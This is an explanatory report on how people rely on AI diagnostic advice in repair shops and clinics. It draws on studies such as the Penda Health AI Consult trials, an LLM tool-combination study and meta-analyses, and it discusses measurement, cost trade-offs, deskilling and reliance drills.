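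Technicians made an engine repair in only 36.6% of the weeks with a high-severity alert, which may be sensible rather than a sign of under-reliance. In Harris and Yellen's model, a repair is worthwhile when the risk of a breakdown exceeds the cost of the repair divided by the cost of the breakdown. Before the tool arrived, a repair cost about $600 in parts and labor. The company put the cost of a breakdown at $5,000 to $10,000, including towing, late deliveries and unhappy drivers. The break-even risk is therefore 6% to 12%, not far below the one-in-seven risk (about 14%) that an alert implies. If the part is scarce or the workshop is full, ignoring the alert can be the right choice.

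The alerts made technicians more likely to repair trucks. Harris and Yellen worked out when PredictFix would have issued high-severity alerts in the six months before the company had it. In those weeks, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair the truck than in the week before, because they had noticed some of the same warning signs themselves. Once they had the tool, the increase was 26.3 points. The estimated effect of the alert is therefore 18.0 points, which is large compared with the 10.5% chance of a repair in an ordinary week.

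Yet the overall repair and breakdown rates hardly changed. Technicians made repairs in 10.8% of truck-weeks before the tool and 10.5% afterwards, and the breakdown rate rose from 1.4% to 1.7%. Both changes could be due to chance. A manager who looked only at these rates would conclude that the tool did nothing.

Harris and Yellen think higher repair costs hid the benefit. They compared the six months before March 2020 with a period that began a year later, after the pandemic had disrupted the supply of parts and labor. The average repair cost $128 more in the later period, and workshops had about 12% more open jobs per truck. To separate the tool's effect from these changes, they built a model that estimates from technicians' choices how risky they thought each truck was. If technicians often repair trucks with a certain pattern of readings, even when repairs are expensive, the model assigns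 that pattern a high perceived risk.

The researchers then checked these inferred beliefs against actual breakdowns. They used the *area under the ROC curve*, which is the chance that the technicians rated a randomly chosen truck-week that ended in a breakdown as riskier than one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The technicians scored 0.598 without the tool and 0.704 with it. The researchers' own best prediction from the same data scored 0.779, so the tool closed a little over half of the gap between the technicians and that prediction.

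They simulate both sets of beliefs under the earlier period's costs and estimate that the tool saves $240 per truck per year if a breakdown costs $5,000, and $480 if it costs $10,000. This is 85% of what technicians would save if they judged every risk as well as the data allow. With breakdowns at $5,000, technicians spend about $300 less on repairs and about $60 more on breakdowns. The tool's main value was in the weeks without an alert, when technicians could leave a healthy truck alone, although the company had bought it to catch breakdowns.

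The extra $60 amounts to one more breakdown a year for every 83 trucks. A delivery company can accept that in exchange for fewer repairs, unless the part is the brakes. An airline couldn't accept a similar increase in breakdowns.

The estimated savings depend on the model, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. There was no comparison fleet without the tool, so technicians may have improved for other reasons. The model also assumes that technicians know nothing about breakdown risk beyond the truck's data, so it would underrate the judgment of a technician who hears a knock in the engine. The finding that technicians got better at ranking trucks by risk deserves more confidence than the dollar figures because it depends on fewer assumptions.

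PredictFix used only data that the technicians already had access to, but they couldn't read 4,000 measurements a day, so in practice they didn't have the same evidence. When a shop estimates how much an AI's evidence overlaps with its technicians', it should therefore count only the data they actually look at. An AI may add a lot if it reads logs that nobody opens, but probably won't if it reads only the same three fault codes as the technician.

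### Who gains from the advice

The same tool can help some workers and hinder others. Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* studied 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. The company had about 7,000 sets of instructions for fixing particular computer problems, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new tool used the text of each help request to list likely sets of instructions, then carried out the one the worker chose.

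Most of the workers received four requests to solve by hand and the same four, with small changes, to solve with the tool. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, and the right instructions were always somewhere on its list. Even so, workers solved 70.3% of requests with the tool and 68.0% by hand, a difference that could be chance. The average hides large differences by experience, shown here as the change in the share of requests solved with the tool, in percentage points:

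| Years of IT experience | All requests | Only requests the worker hadn't seen before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | −21 | −29 |
| More than 3, up to 6 | +16 | −1 |
| More than 6, up to 9 | +20 | +21 |
| More than 9 | −5 | +5 |

The loss among beginners and the gain among workers with seven to nine years of experience appear in both columns. The gain in the second row disappears in the smaller sample, so it is less certain. Neither change in the last row is clearly different from zero.

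Workers turned down about one in six of the tool's correct first suggestions and followed nearly two thirds of its wrong ones. These rates aren't the *r* and *s* of the earlier hospital example, because nobody recorded what the workers would have chosen unaided. Wrong suggestions were rare, so rejecting correct ones did more damage overall than following wrong ones.

Beginners and veterans seem to have rejected good advice for different reasons. In interviews, beginners said they couldn't tell whether a suggestion was right and thought it easier to solve the problem by hand than to clean up after a wrong fix. The most experienced workers understood the problems but worried that an automated fix might bring down a connected system, and they felt they would be held responsible.

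Part of the beginners' loss may come from how the experiment was scored. A worker who distrusted every suggestion could set the request aside to solve by hand later, which counted as a failure. In normal work, this might only have caused a delay. The company also gave senior and junior staff different requests, although each worker handled similar requests with and without the tool.

Allen and Choudhury suggest telling beginners how accurate the tool is, and giving veterans more insight into its reasoning and more control over it. They didn't test either remedy. In a repair shop, a tool for veterans might list what an automatic reset will change before the technician approves it.

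Advice can also slow people down without misleading them. In the machine-tool experiment, 45 students repaired a model of a safety-switch circuit with nine parts, four of them faulty. Fifteen followed a fault tree, a fixed sequence of checks. Another fifteen saw a screen that showed how likely each part was to be faulty, supposedly according to an AI. The last fifteen, recruited later, had no aid.

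| | Average time | Average number of parts checked |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 477 seconds | 8.2 |
| "AI" probabilities | 563 seconds | 8.1 |
| No aid | 390 seconds | 6.6 |

The researchers simulated the AI by assigning its probabilities at random, but in such a way that a student who followed them would finish in eight checks, as with the fault tree. The experiment therefore can't show whether a good AI speeds up repairs. It does show that uninformative advice can slow them down, here by nearly three minutes on a job that took unaided students six and a half, although the late recruitment of the unaided group weakens that comparison. Part of the delay came from the screen, which listed all nine parts at once and, the researchers estimate, took 2.65 seconds longer to use per check than the fault tree. The groups also replaced some good parts by mistake, but too few to show a difference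 between them.

### Looking at the evidence without seeing it

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested what happens when a reliable diagnostic aid is suddenly wrong. They trained 56 engineering students to find faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Fourteen students worked alone. The other 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault, and could check its diagnosis by opening readings, usually two to four. The trainers had warned them that the aid wasn't perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

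The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and wrong about the next. Eighteen of the 42 students who used it followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. These figures suggest that the aid misled roughly 40% of the students who would have been right alone.

Of the 18 students who went wrong, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was mistaken. But they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down.

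Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why. They had 88 other students use the aid, stopped the simulation as soon as each had responded to a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis, and six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them, but four couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.

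This is a problem for any shop that treats opening the evidence as proof that the technician checked it. A technician can click on a voltage reading, or hold a meter to the terminal, and still miss that the number contradicts the AI's diagnosis. Having the technician write the measured value beside the value the diagnosis implies would probably help. Better still, the technician could take the measurement before seeing the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues didn't test either step.

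In the experiment, half of the 88 students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 followed its later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Their stated trust in the aid gradually recovered, but they kept checking more thoroughly than the others. A shop could get the same benefit by including a wrong diagnosis from the aid in its training, although the experiment lasted hours and can't show whether the effect would persist for months.

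Even the first experiment doesn't show that the students would have been better off without the aid. When the aid was right, students using it diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. When it was wrong, they diagnosed 57% correctly, compared with 93%. The aid therefore raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points when right and lowered it by about 36 when wrong. At those rates, an aid that is right more than about 80% of the time prevents more errors than it causes, and this one was right 95% of the time. It could still do more harm than good if the errors it causes are much more harmful than the ones it prevents, as they could be in a real space capsule.

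### A language model between the tool and the technician

Many plants already have specialized software that diagnoses faults from sensor data. Engineers are now proposing to add a language model that reads the software's diagnosis along with sensor summaries, maintenance records and technicians' notes, and gives the technician a single answer. Diagnosis would then involve the software, the language model and the technician, who may see only the language model's answer.

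*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested this arrangement on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, some normal and the rest with one of five faults. Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed each run from a numerical summary, then again with the result of a simple statistical tool added to the prompt.

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.67% |
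| Language model with the tool's verdict | 77.43% |
| Tool alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect selector | 92.76% |

The perfect selector is a hypothetical system that picks the right answer whenever either the tool or the unaided language model has it. The tool made the language models much more accurate, and a developer is likely to advertise that comparison. But a technician would have been more accurate using the tool's verdict alone, by 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0).

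The tool and the unaided model were both wrong in 7.2% of cases, only slightly more than the 5.9% we would expect if their errors were independent. The problem was that the language models, when combining the two answers, rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. In the 295 cases where the tool was right and the unaided model was wrong, the combined answer was still wrong in 140, almost half. In the 99 cases where the model was right and the tool was wrong, the combined answer became wrong in only 15.

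The averages don't show how differently the models responded to the tool. On its own, Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the tool, but it adopted none of the tool's 15 corrections and kept all 15 of its own right answers. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 97% of the corrections but kept only three of its 12 right answers. Neither model distinguished good advice from bad, and a shop would need different safeguards for each.

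Better instructions didn't solve the problem. When Kim told the models to weigh both sources and defer to neither automatically, they accepted only six wrong verdicts but missed 161 corrections. When the prompt also included the model's own earlier diagnosis, they accepted no wrong verdicts but missed 215 corrections, and accuracy fell to 72.2%. This looks like anchoring, but the earlier diagnosis came right before the final instruction, so its position may have mattered. More reasoning made four of the models more accurate on their own but didn't clearly close the gap with the tool.

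Kim's prompt may have made the models too skeptical, because it described the tool's verdict as a prior rather than as physical evidence. He also chose a tool that disagreed with the models often enough to study, so combining the models with another tool might help less. In 22 comparisons on real bearing-vibration data, the combination clearly beat the better source once and clearly lost three times, and the other 18 were inconclusive. These results don't rule out that a language model can combine sources well, but they do show that a shop should use its own past faults to test the combination against the tool alone before showing technicians the combined verdict in place of the tool's.

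More specific evidence may protect a language model from bad advice. In one set of bearing tests, Kim gave the models the vibration frequencies that each type of damage should produce, along with measurements at those frequencies. Among cases the models could diagnose with or without this information, having it made them switch from a right answer to a wrong one less often, by about 25 percentage points on average. Regrouping the chemical plant's readings by subsystem, without adding new information, had no clear effect.

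The arrangement also makes it easy to count one source as two. Wrong verdicts turned 15 of the models' right answers into wrong ones, and 14 of the new answers were exact copies of the tool's label. In those 14 cases, a technician who saw the language model agree with the tool would have been seeing the tool's opinion repeated.

Suppose a technician thinks a truck's gearbox module and its connector are equally likely to be at fault. A diagnostic tool that is right 80% of the time in such cases identifies the module. The odds are now 4 to 1, so the module has an 80% chance of being the cause. A language model that was given the tool's result also identifies the module. If the technician treats the model's answer as independent and equally reliable evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the model only repeated the tool's result, the chance is still 80%, and the risk of buying the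 wrong part is 20% instead of 6%. Counting the same evidence twice in this way is a case of correlation neglect. A technician whose own suspicion came from the tool's fault code could count that evidence a third time and reach 98%.

The blind arrangement helps here too. The language model should diagnose the fault before it receives the tool's diagnosis. If it changes its answer after reading the tool's, the new answer shouldn't count as confirmation.

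### Check the cheap cause first

A technician with two opinions often doesn't need to settle which is right before deciding what to check first. Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse described a rule for this in 1995, which is to start with whatever has the highest probability of being the cause per unit of cost. A less likely cause may therefore come first if it costs less to check.

For the pickup truck that gets stuck in second gear, the AI gives a 60% chance that the circuit board in the control module is dead, a 30% chance that the problem is the connector, which the technician suspects, and a 10% chance that it is something else. A new board costs $900, and checking and reseating the connector costs $20.

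- **Connector first.** The shop spends $20. In the 70% of cases where that doesn't fix the truck, it also spends $900 on the board. The average is 20 + 0.7 × 900 = $650.
- **Board first.** The shop spends $900. In the 40% of cases where that doesn't fix the truck, it also spends $20 on the connector. The average is 900 + 0.4 × 20 = $908.

If neither repair works, the shop has spent $920 and faces the same further costs whichever it tried first, so the calculation can leave those out. Checking the connector first saves $258 on average, even though the board is twice as likely to be the cause by the AI's estimate. The shop can therefore start with the connector without settling the disagreement between the technician and the AI.

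The result also doesn't depend on the AI's percentages being accurate. Replacing the board costs 45 times as much as checking the connector, so it should come first only if the board is more than 45 times as likely to be the cause. If the AI gave the board 85% and the connector only 5%, checking the connector would still come first.

The dispute matters more when the two repairs cost about the same. Suppose the technician's candidate is a $700 wiring harness instead of a $20 connector. The AI gives the board a 60% chance of being at fault and the harness 30%, while the technician gives the reverse, so they disagree about which part to replace first. If the shop weights both opinions equally, each part has a 45% chance, and starting with the harness costs $1,195 on average. A test that reliably showed which part, if either, was at fault would cut average spending on these two parts to $720,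 so it would be worth up to $475 to the shop.

Time out of service can also change the order. The $650 and $908 ignore the cost of testing the truck after each repair. If every round of repair and testing also costs the owner a day's lost work, doing both repairs at once may be cheaper:

| Cost of each round | Connector first | Board first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $650 | $908 | $920 |
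| $200 | $990 | $1,188 | $1,120 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $1,608 | $1,420 |
| $1,000 | $2,350 | $2,308 | $1,920 |

Starting with the connector is cheapest until a round of testing costs about $386. Above that, doing both together is cheapest. Replacing the board first is never cheapest in this example, although a technician who simply followed the more probable diagnosis would do that. In a data center where other machines are waiting, a round of testing may cost far more than any part.

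### When the rule fails

The rule gives the lowest average cost only when the machine has one fault, a test after each repair reliably shows whether it worked, and the order of the repairs doesn't change what they cost. Real repairs may not meet these conditions.

The cost of a check includes the harm it might do. If checking the connector carried a 1-in-200 chance of a $100,000 accident, its average cost would rise from $20 to $520, and the board would come first. But a shop shouldn't weigh a technician's life against the price of a circuit board. It should disconnect the power or support the load before checking, and rule out any check it can't make safe. Testing after the repair can be dangerous too, so a truck with suspect brakes, for example, shouldn't go back on the road to see whether the fault returns.

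**Intermittent faults.** If a fault comes and goes, one clean test after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the truck gets stuck in second gear on only one drive in five. The technician reseats the connector, which had a 30% chance of being the cause, and the next drive goes well. Even if the repair had done nothing, the drive would go well 80% of the time. The chance that the truck is fixed rises only from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 35%. After ten clean drives, the chance is about 80%.

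The cost of the connector check should therefore include those ten drives, or the cost of a second visit if the shop returns the truck too early. Provoking the fault may be quicker. If wiggling the connector makes the gearbox fail every time, the technician can reseat the connector and wiggle it again. The shop should also tell the AI how often the fault occurs, since "no fault found on test" means something quite different for a constant fault than for an intermittent one.

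Swapping a part can hide the cause of a fault. When a new board temporarily fixes a bad connection, the technician records that the old board was dead. The shop can use the rule to decide what to do next, but not to correct that record.

Over time, such records can distort the AI's advice. Suppose 100 trucks have this fault, and the cause is the board in 60, the connector in 30 and something else in 10. If the shop always replaces the board first, and reseating the connector during that job fixes the 30 connector faults for long enough that the repairs are logged as successes, the log will show 90 successful board replacements. An AI trained on that log will give the board a 90% chance of being the cause and the connector none. A technician who suspects the connector will then be contradicted by both a confident AI and a long record of successful repairs, which rest on the same mistake.

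The remedy is to make one change at a time and test after each, at least when the shop can tolerate the extra round. If the shop has to do both at once, it should record the cause as unknown and test the old board on a bench before throwing it away. The technician can also put the old board back if it is safe to do so. If the truck still works, the board wasn't the problem, and the shop can keep the new one for a truck that needs it.

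## Test whether it helps in use and keep checking

People who use a tool aren't always good judges of whether it works. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, all 36 clinicians who answered a survey about an AI tool called AI Consult said it improved their care. A randomized trial of the same tool then found no clear benefit to patients.

### One tool, two studies

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. AI Consult checks the patient's record while the officer fills it in. When the officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge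 but can then leave everything unchanged. The AI receives the officer's diagnosis before commenting, so it critiques that diagnosis rather than giving an independent second opinion.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

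Many of those errors probably made no difference the patient could notice. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, only about 4% of those who answered said they weren't feeling better. The raters also often disagreed about whether a diagnosis was wrong. When two of them read the same record, their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The raters saw only what the clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, where raters could most easily mistake a fuller note for better care. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

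*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test, which followed almost immediately. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

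The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors judged each event without knowing which group the patient was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
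| Death or hospital stay | 14 patients | 17 patients |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favors the AI, but this interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

The panel also rated 2,000 records. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the researchers detected no improvement in most of the care they measured directly, including antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs, and new diagnoses of high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the better ratings may reflect better writing rather than better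 care.

The tool was at least cheap. Using the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Patients in the AI group had slightly more treatment failures, yet the adjusted result leans in the AI's favor. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it probably arose because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%.

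Such an imbalance can reverse a comparison. Here is an invented example in which the AI prevents a fifth of the failures at each of two clinics:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 68 of 1,700 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 33 of 3,300 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 112 of 5,000 (2.2%) | 101 of 5,000 (2.0%) |

The AI helps at both clinics, but looks harmful overall because more of its patients went to Clinic A. A few busy officers with unusually high failure rates could have a similar effect. The adjusted figure is fairer, since it compares patients within clinics and was the trial's main analysis. A hospital can avoid most of this problem by randomizing separately within each clinic or department, as Penda did in the first study.

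The researchers conclude in the trial's abstract that AI Consult "did not reduce treatment failure", which is a little too strong. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The interval for the effect runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The trial therefore can't rule out a reduction near the favorable end, which would be a very good result, but it does make a large increase in failures unlikely.

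Testing in use provides much less evidence about rare disasters. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients, about as many as in the Swedish breast screening trial.

The trial may also understate what the tool can do. It began four days after the first study ended, at mostly the same clinics, so some officers in the group without AI may have used the tool in the preceding months and kept habits they learned from it. Officers in that group could also learn from colleagues who had the tool. Penda had coached clinicians to act on the alerts during the main part of the first study, while the trial added no incentives to use them.

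### A thousand serious alerts

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what the officers did about them.

| | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Officer followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer didn't follow it | 23.2% |
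| Panel found the officer's response justified | 28.4% |

Officers seem to have under-relied on the advice on a large scale. The panel found 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, but officers fully accepted the advice in only 195. Even if all 195 acceptances were unjustified, so were at least 521 of the 805 responses in which an officer followed the advice only partly or not at all.

But we can't calculate *r*, the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right and they were wrong, from the review. Advice can be safe and appropriate without correcting a wrong diagnosis. For example, Penda wanted a red alert whenever vital signs were missing, and an officer who ignores it may still have the right diagnosis.

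Partial acceptance is even harder to interpret. An officer who gets three suggestions may follow two because the clinic doesn't stock the third drug. In the first study, some clinicians complained that the AI recommended treatments they couldn't get. One said it gave red alerts for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient couldn't keep medicine down. Others had sent the patient to the pharmacy before finishing the notes, so the alert came too late. The panel judged from the records, so it probably called some responses "unjustified" when the officer had a good reason but hadn't written it down.

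Reviewing only red alerts also leaves out the errors the AI didn't flag. In the first study, the doctors on the rating panel found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where AI Consult's last check of the diagnosis was red and 20.5% where it was green. The colors are informative, but an officer who relies on a green check will miss some errors.

Despite these doubts, officers probably rejected too much good advice. The first study provides separate evidence, because Penda also ran AI Consult in *shadow mode* for clinicians without access, checking their records and logging alerts without showing them. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts was changing little. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how they ranked. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see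 the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% in the first month to 16% afterwards, but the two estimates are too uncertain for us to be sure that the coaching caused the improvement.

When clinicians are ranked by their number of unresolved alerts, they can improve their rank by following bad advice or by writing whatever satisfies the software. A clinic that rewards a low number should also review a sample of the alerts that staff resolved.

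GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably catch more of the errors that got a green check. It would improve the red alerts less, because they were already appropriate nine times out of ten. The clinic has more to gain from better timing and from suggestions that officers can carry out for those alerts.

### What the pooled studies show

Many studies examine language models in medicine, but few test whether the models help the people using them, which is what a hospital needs to know. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies up to September 2025. Wang and colleagues, searching up to June 2025, found only ten studies that met their criteria for comparing people working with a language model to people working without one.

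Only two of the ten studies measured diagnostic accuracy in a way that Wang and colleagues could combine. Accuracy was 1.59 times as high with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to be useful. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points (0.7 to 9.1). The researchers estimated that the result of another such study might fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

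*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors. The benefit, measured as Hedges' *g* (the difference between two groups in standard deviations), was 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.29), so an average doctor with AI would do better than about 58% of doctors without it. An update with 42 studies put the benefit at 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). Most of the studies used simulated cases or hadn't yet gone through peer review.

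Reviews that also consider the AI working alone report much less favorable results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents do nearly all the work of finding and combining new experiments, puts the gap at −0.35.

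These results are compatible with Tretow and colleagues' because the comparison is different. A team can do much better than the doctor alone and still do worse than the AI alone, as in the hypothetical hospital when its doctors reject two thirds of the good advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. As models improve, such losses will become more common unless people get better at recognizing when the AI is right.

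People may get better at working with an AI with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that experiments should let participants learn how to do this and measure that learning. A one-hour experiment can't show what a doctor would do after six months of finding out when the AI was right and when she was.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 clinical studies and also found that teams rarely get the full benefit of combining people and AI. The benefit was greater when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time, which counts against the blind arrangement, in which the doctor answers first. A hospital could show the AI's output from the start in routine cases and still require blind first answers in a random sample, so that it can keep measuring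 how the doctors and the AI each perform separately.

### A certified program that saved only time

Regulatory approval doesn't show whether a tool improves diagnosis. Prof. Valmed, a language model for doctors, received the CE mark in March 2025, which allows it to be sold for medical use in the European Union. In the ALLIANCE trial, described in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases with Prof. Valmed or with their usual resources.

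| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Right first diagnosis, before any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Right first diagnosis, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The first row comes from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Without the second group, the program would have got credit for an 11-point gain that doctors could also get by looking things up.

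The program alone was right 33.3% of the time, so doctors had little to gain from its advice. An AI much more accurate than its users might have produced a different result. The trial also used only three cases, all of rare or unusual diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

Saving almost two minutes per case without losing accuracy is still useful. Worryingly, though, doctors using the program became more confident than their accuracy justified. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Knitza and colleagues also found signs of substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, the reverse of what the alert review suggests about Penda. A hospital therefore can't assume it knows whether its own staff will rely on the AI too much or too little.

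### What to count after launch

A hospital or repair shop can run its own version of the Penda studies by giving the tool to a random half of the staff at each site and running it in shadow mode for the rest. After a few months, the hospital or shop compares the two groups on measures such as these.

| | Clinic | Repair shop |
|---|---|---|
| Missed causes | Unplanned hospital stays within 14 days of a visit | Machines that return with the same fault |
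| Needless work | Tests and treatments that turned out to be unnecessary | Replaced parts that pass a bench test |
| Use of advice | Corrected errors, induced errors and needless rejections | The same |
| Time | Minutes per visit | Hours out of service |
| Serious events | Every death or severe injury | Every accident or near miss |

Reviewers should rate a sample of diagnoses from both groups, because serious outcomes are too rare to show a modest benefit. A clinic with Penda's rates would need about 1,100 rated visits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in diagnostic errors from 35% to 29%. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 patients per group. Both samples should be about 50% larger than this, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

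Ratings can improve just because the notes do, so here too a later finding is a better standard where one exists. It also makes sense to have human reviewers rate at least part of the sample. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the Penda records, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. One possible reason is that clinicians had learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

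Patient satisfaction can be misleading too. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medication went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate medication. A clinic that judged quality by how few patients went elsewhere might reward needless prescriptions.

Shadow mode raises an ethical problem that the hospital should settle before the trial starts. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a Penda clinician who didn't have access to AI Consult. The software had logged several red alerts about the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. The hospital could send the few silent alerts that suggest immediate danger to a senior clinician. This would slightly weaken the comparison, but the added safety seems worth it.

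### Check whether people are losing skill

Someone who always has help may get worse at working without it. This matters when the software is down, but also when it is running, because a doctor who no longer recognizes a clot can't overrule an AI that has missed one.

Agweyu and colleagues warn about loss of skill and cite the best-known evidence for it, a 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy centers by Budzyń and colleagues. The centers had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the video. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

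Critics pointed out that this was an observational study, so the two sets of patients may have differed. The centers also did far more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, and busier doctors may find fewer growths for reasons unrelated to skill. These objections are reasonable, and the study doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse, but a six-point drop is large enough that a hospital should check for a similar drop among its own doctors.

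The Penda data suggest the opposite. The share of visits in which the AI's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer red alerts. Nobody removed the tool to test how well they worked without it.

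AI Consult comments on a plan the clinician has already made, while the colonoscopy software marks growths as the doctor searches. People may keep more of their skill when they have to commit to an answer first, but these two studies are too different to show it.

A hospital can check for lost skill in two ways. If doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the hospital can track the accuracy of those first answers every month without extra work. But a drop could mean that doctors are trying less hard because they know the AI's answer is coming, not that they have lost skill. To separate the two, the hospital can have doctors diagnose a set of past cases without AI before launch, and a different set of similar difficulty every six months. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90.5% to 85% takes roughly 550 answers each time, or 22 each from 25 doctors, which is enough to judge a department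 but not an individual doctor.

A repair shop can do this more easily by switching the tool off for a few randomly chosen jobs where a wrong first guess would do little harm.

### Drills with planted errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly putting mistakes into an AI's advice to see whether people catch them. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own employees. The steps are to choose the mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm and then help those who failed, starting with a simple warning. The paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show that drills reduce errors.

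A drill is most realistic when it happens unannounced during normal work. Hunter and colleagues recognize that this is dangerous in medicine, and suggest that managers avoid running drills during emergencies or let some doctors suspend them. Even with these safeguards, unannounced drills seem too risky for diagnosis, because false advice about a real patient may reach the chart or a colleague before anyone corrects it. A doctor who finds out about the drill may also distrust the next real warning. Drills that use past cases on a training system are safer, although doctors may be more careful there than on a busy night.

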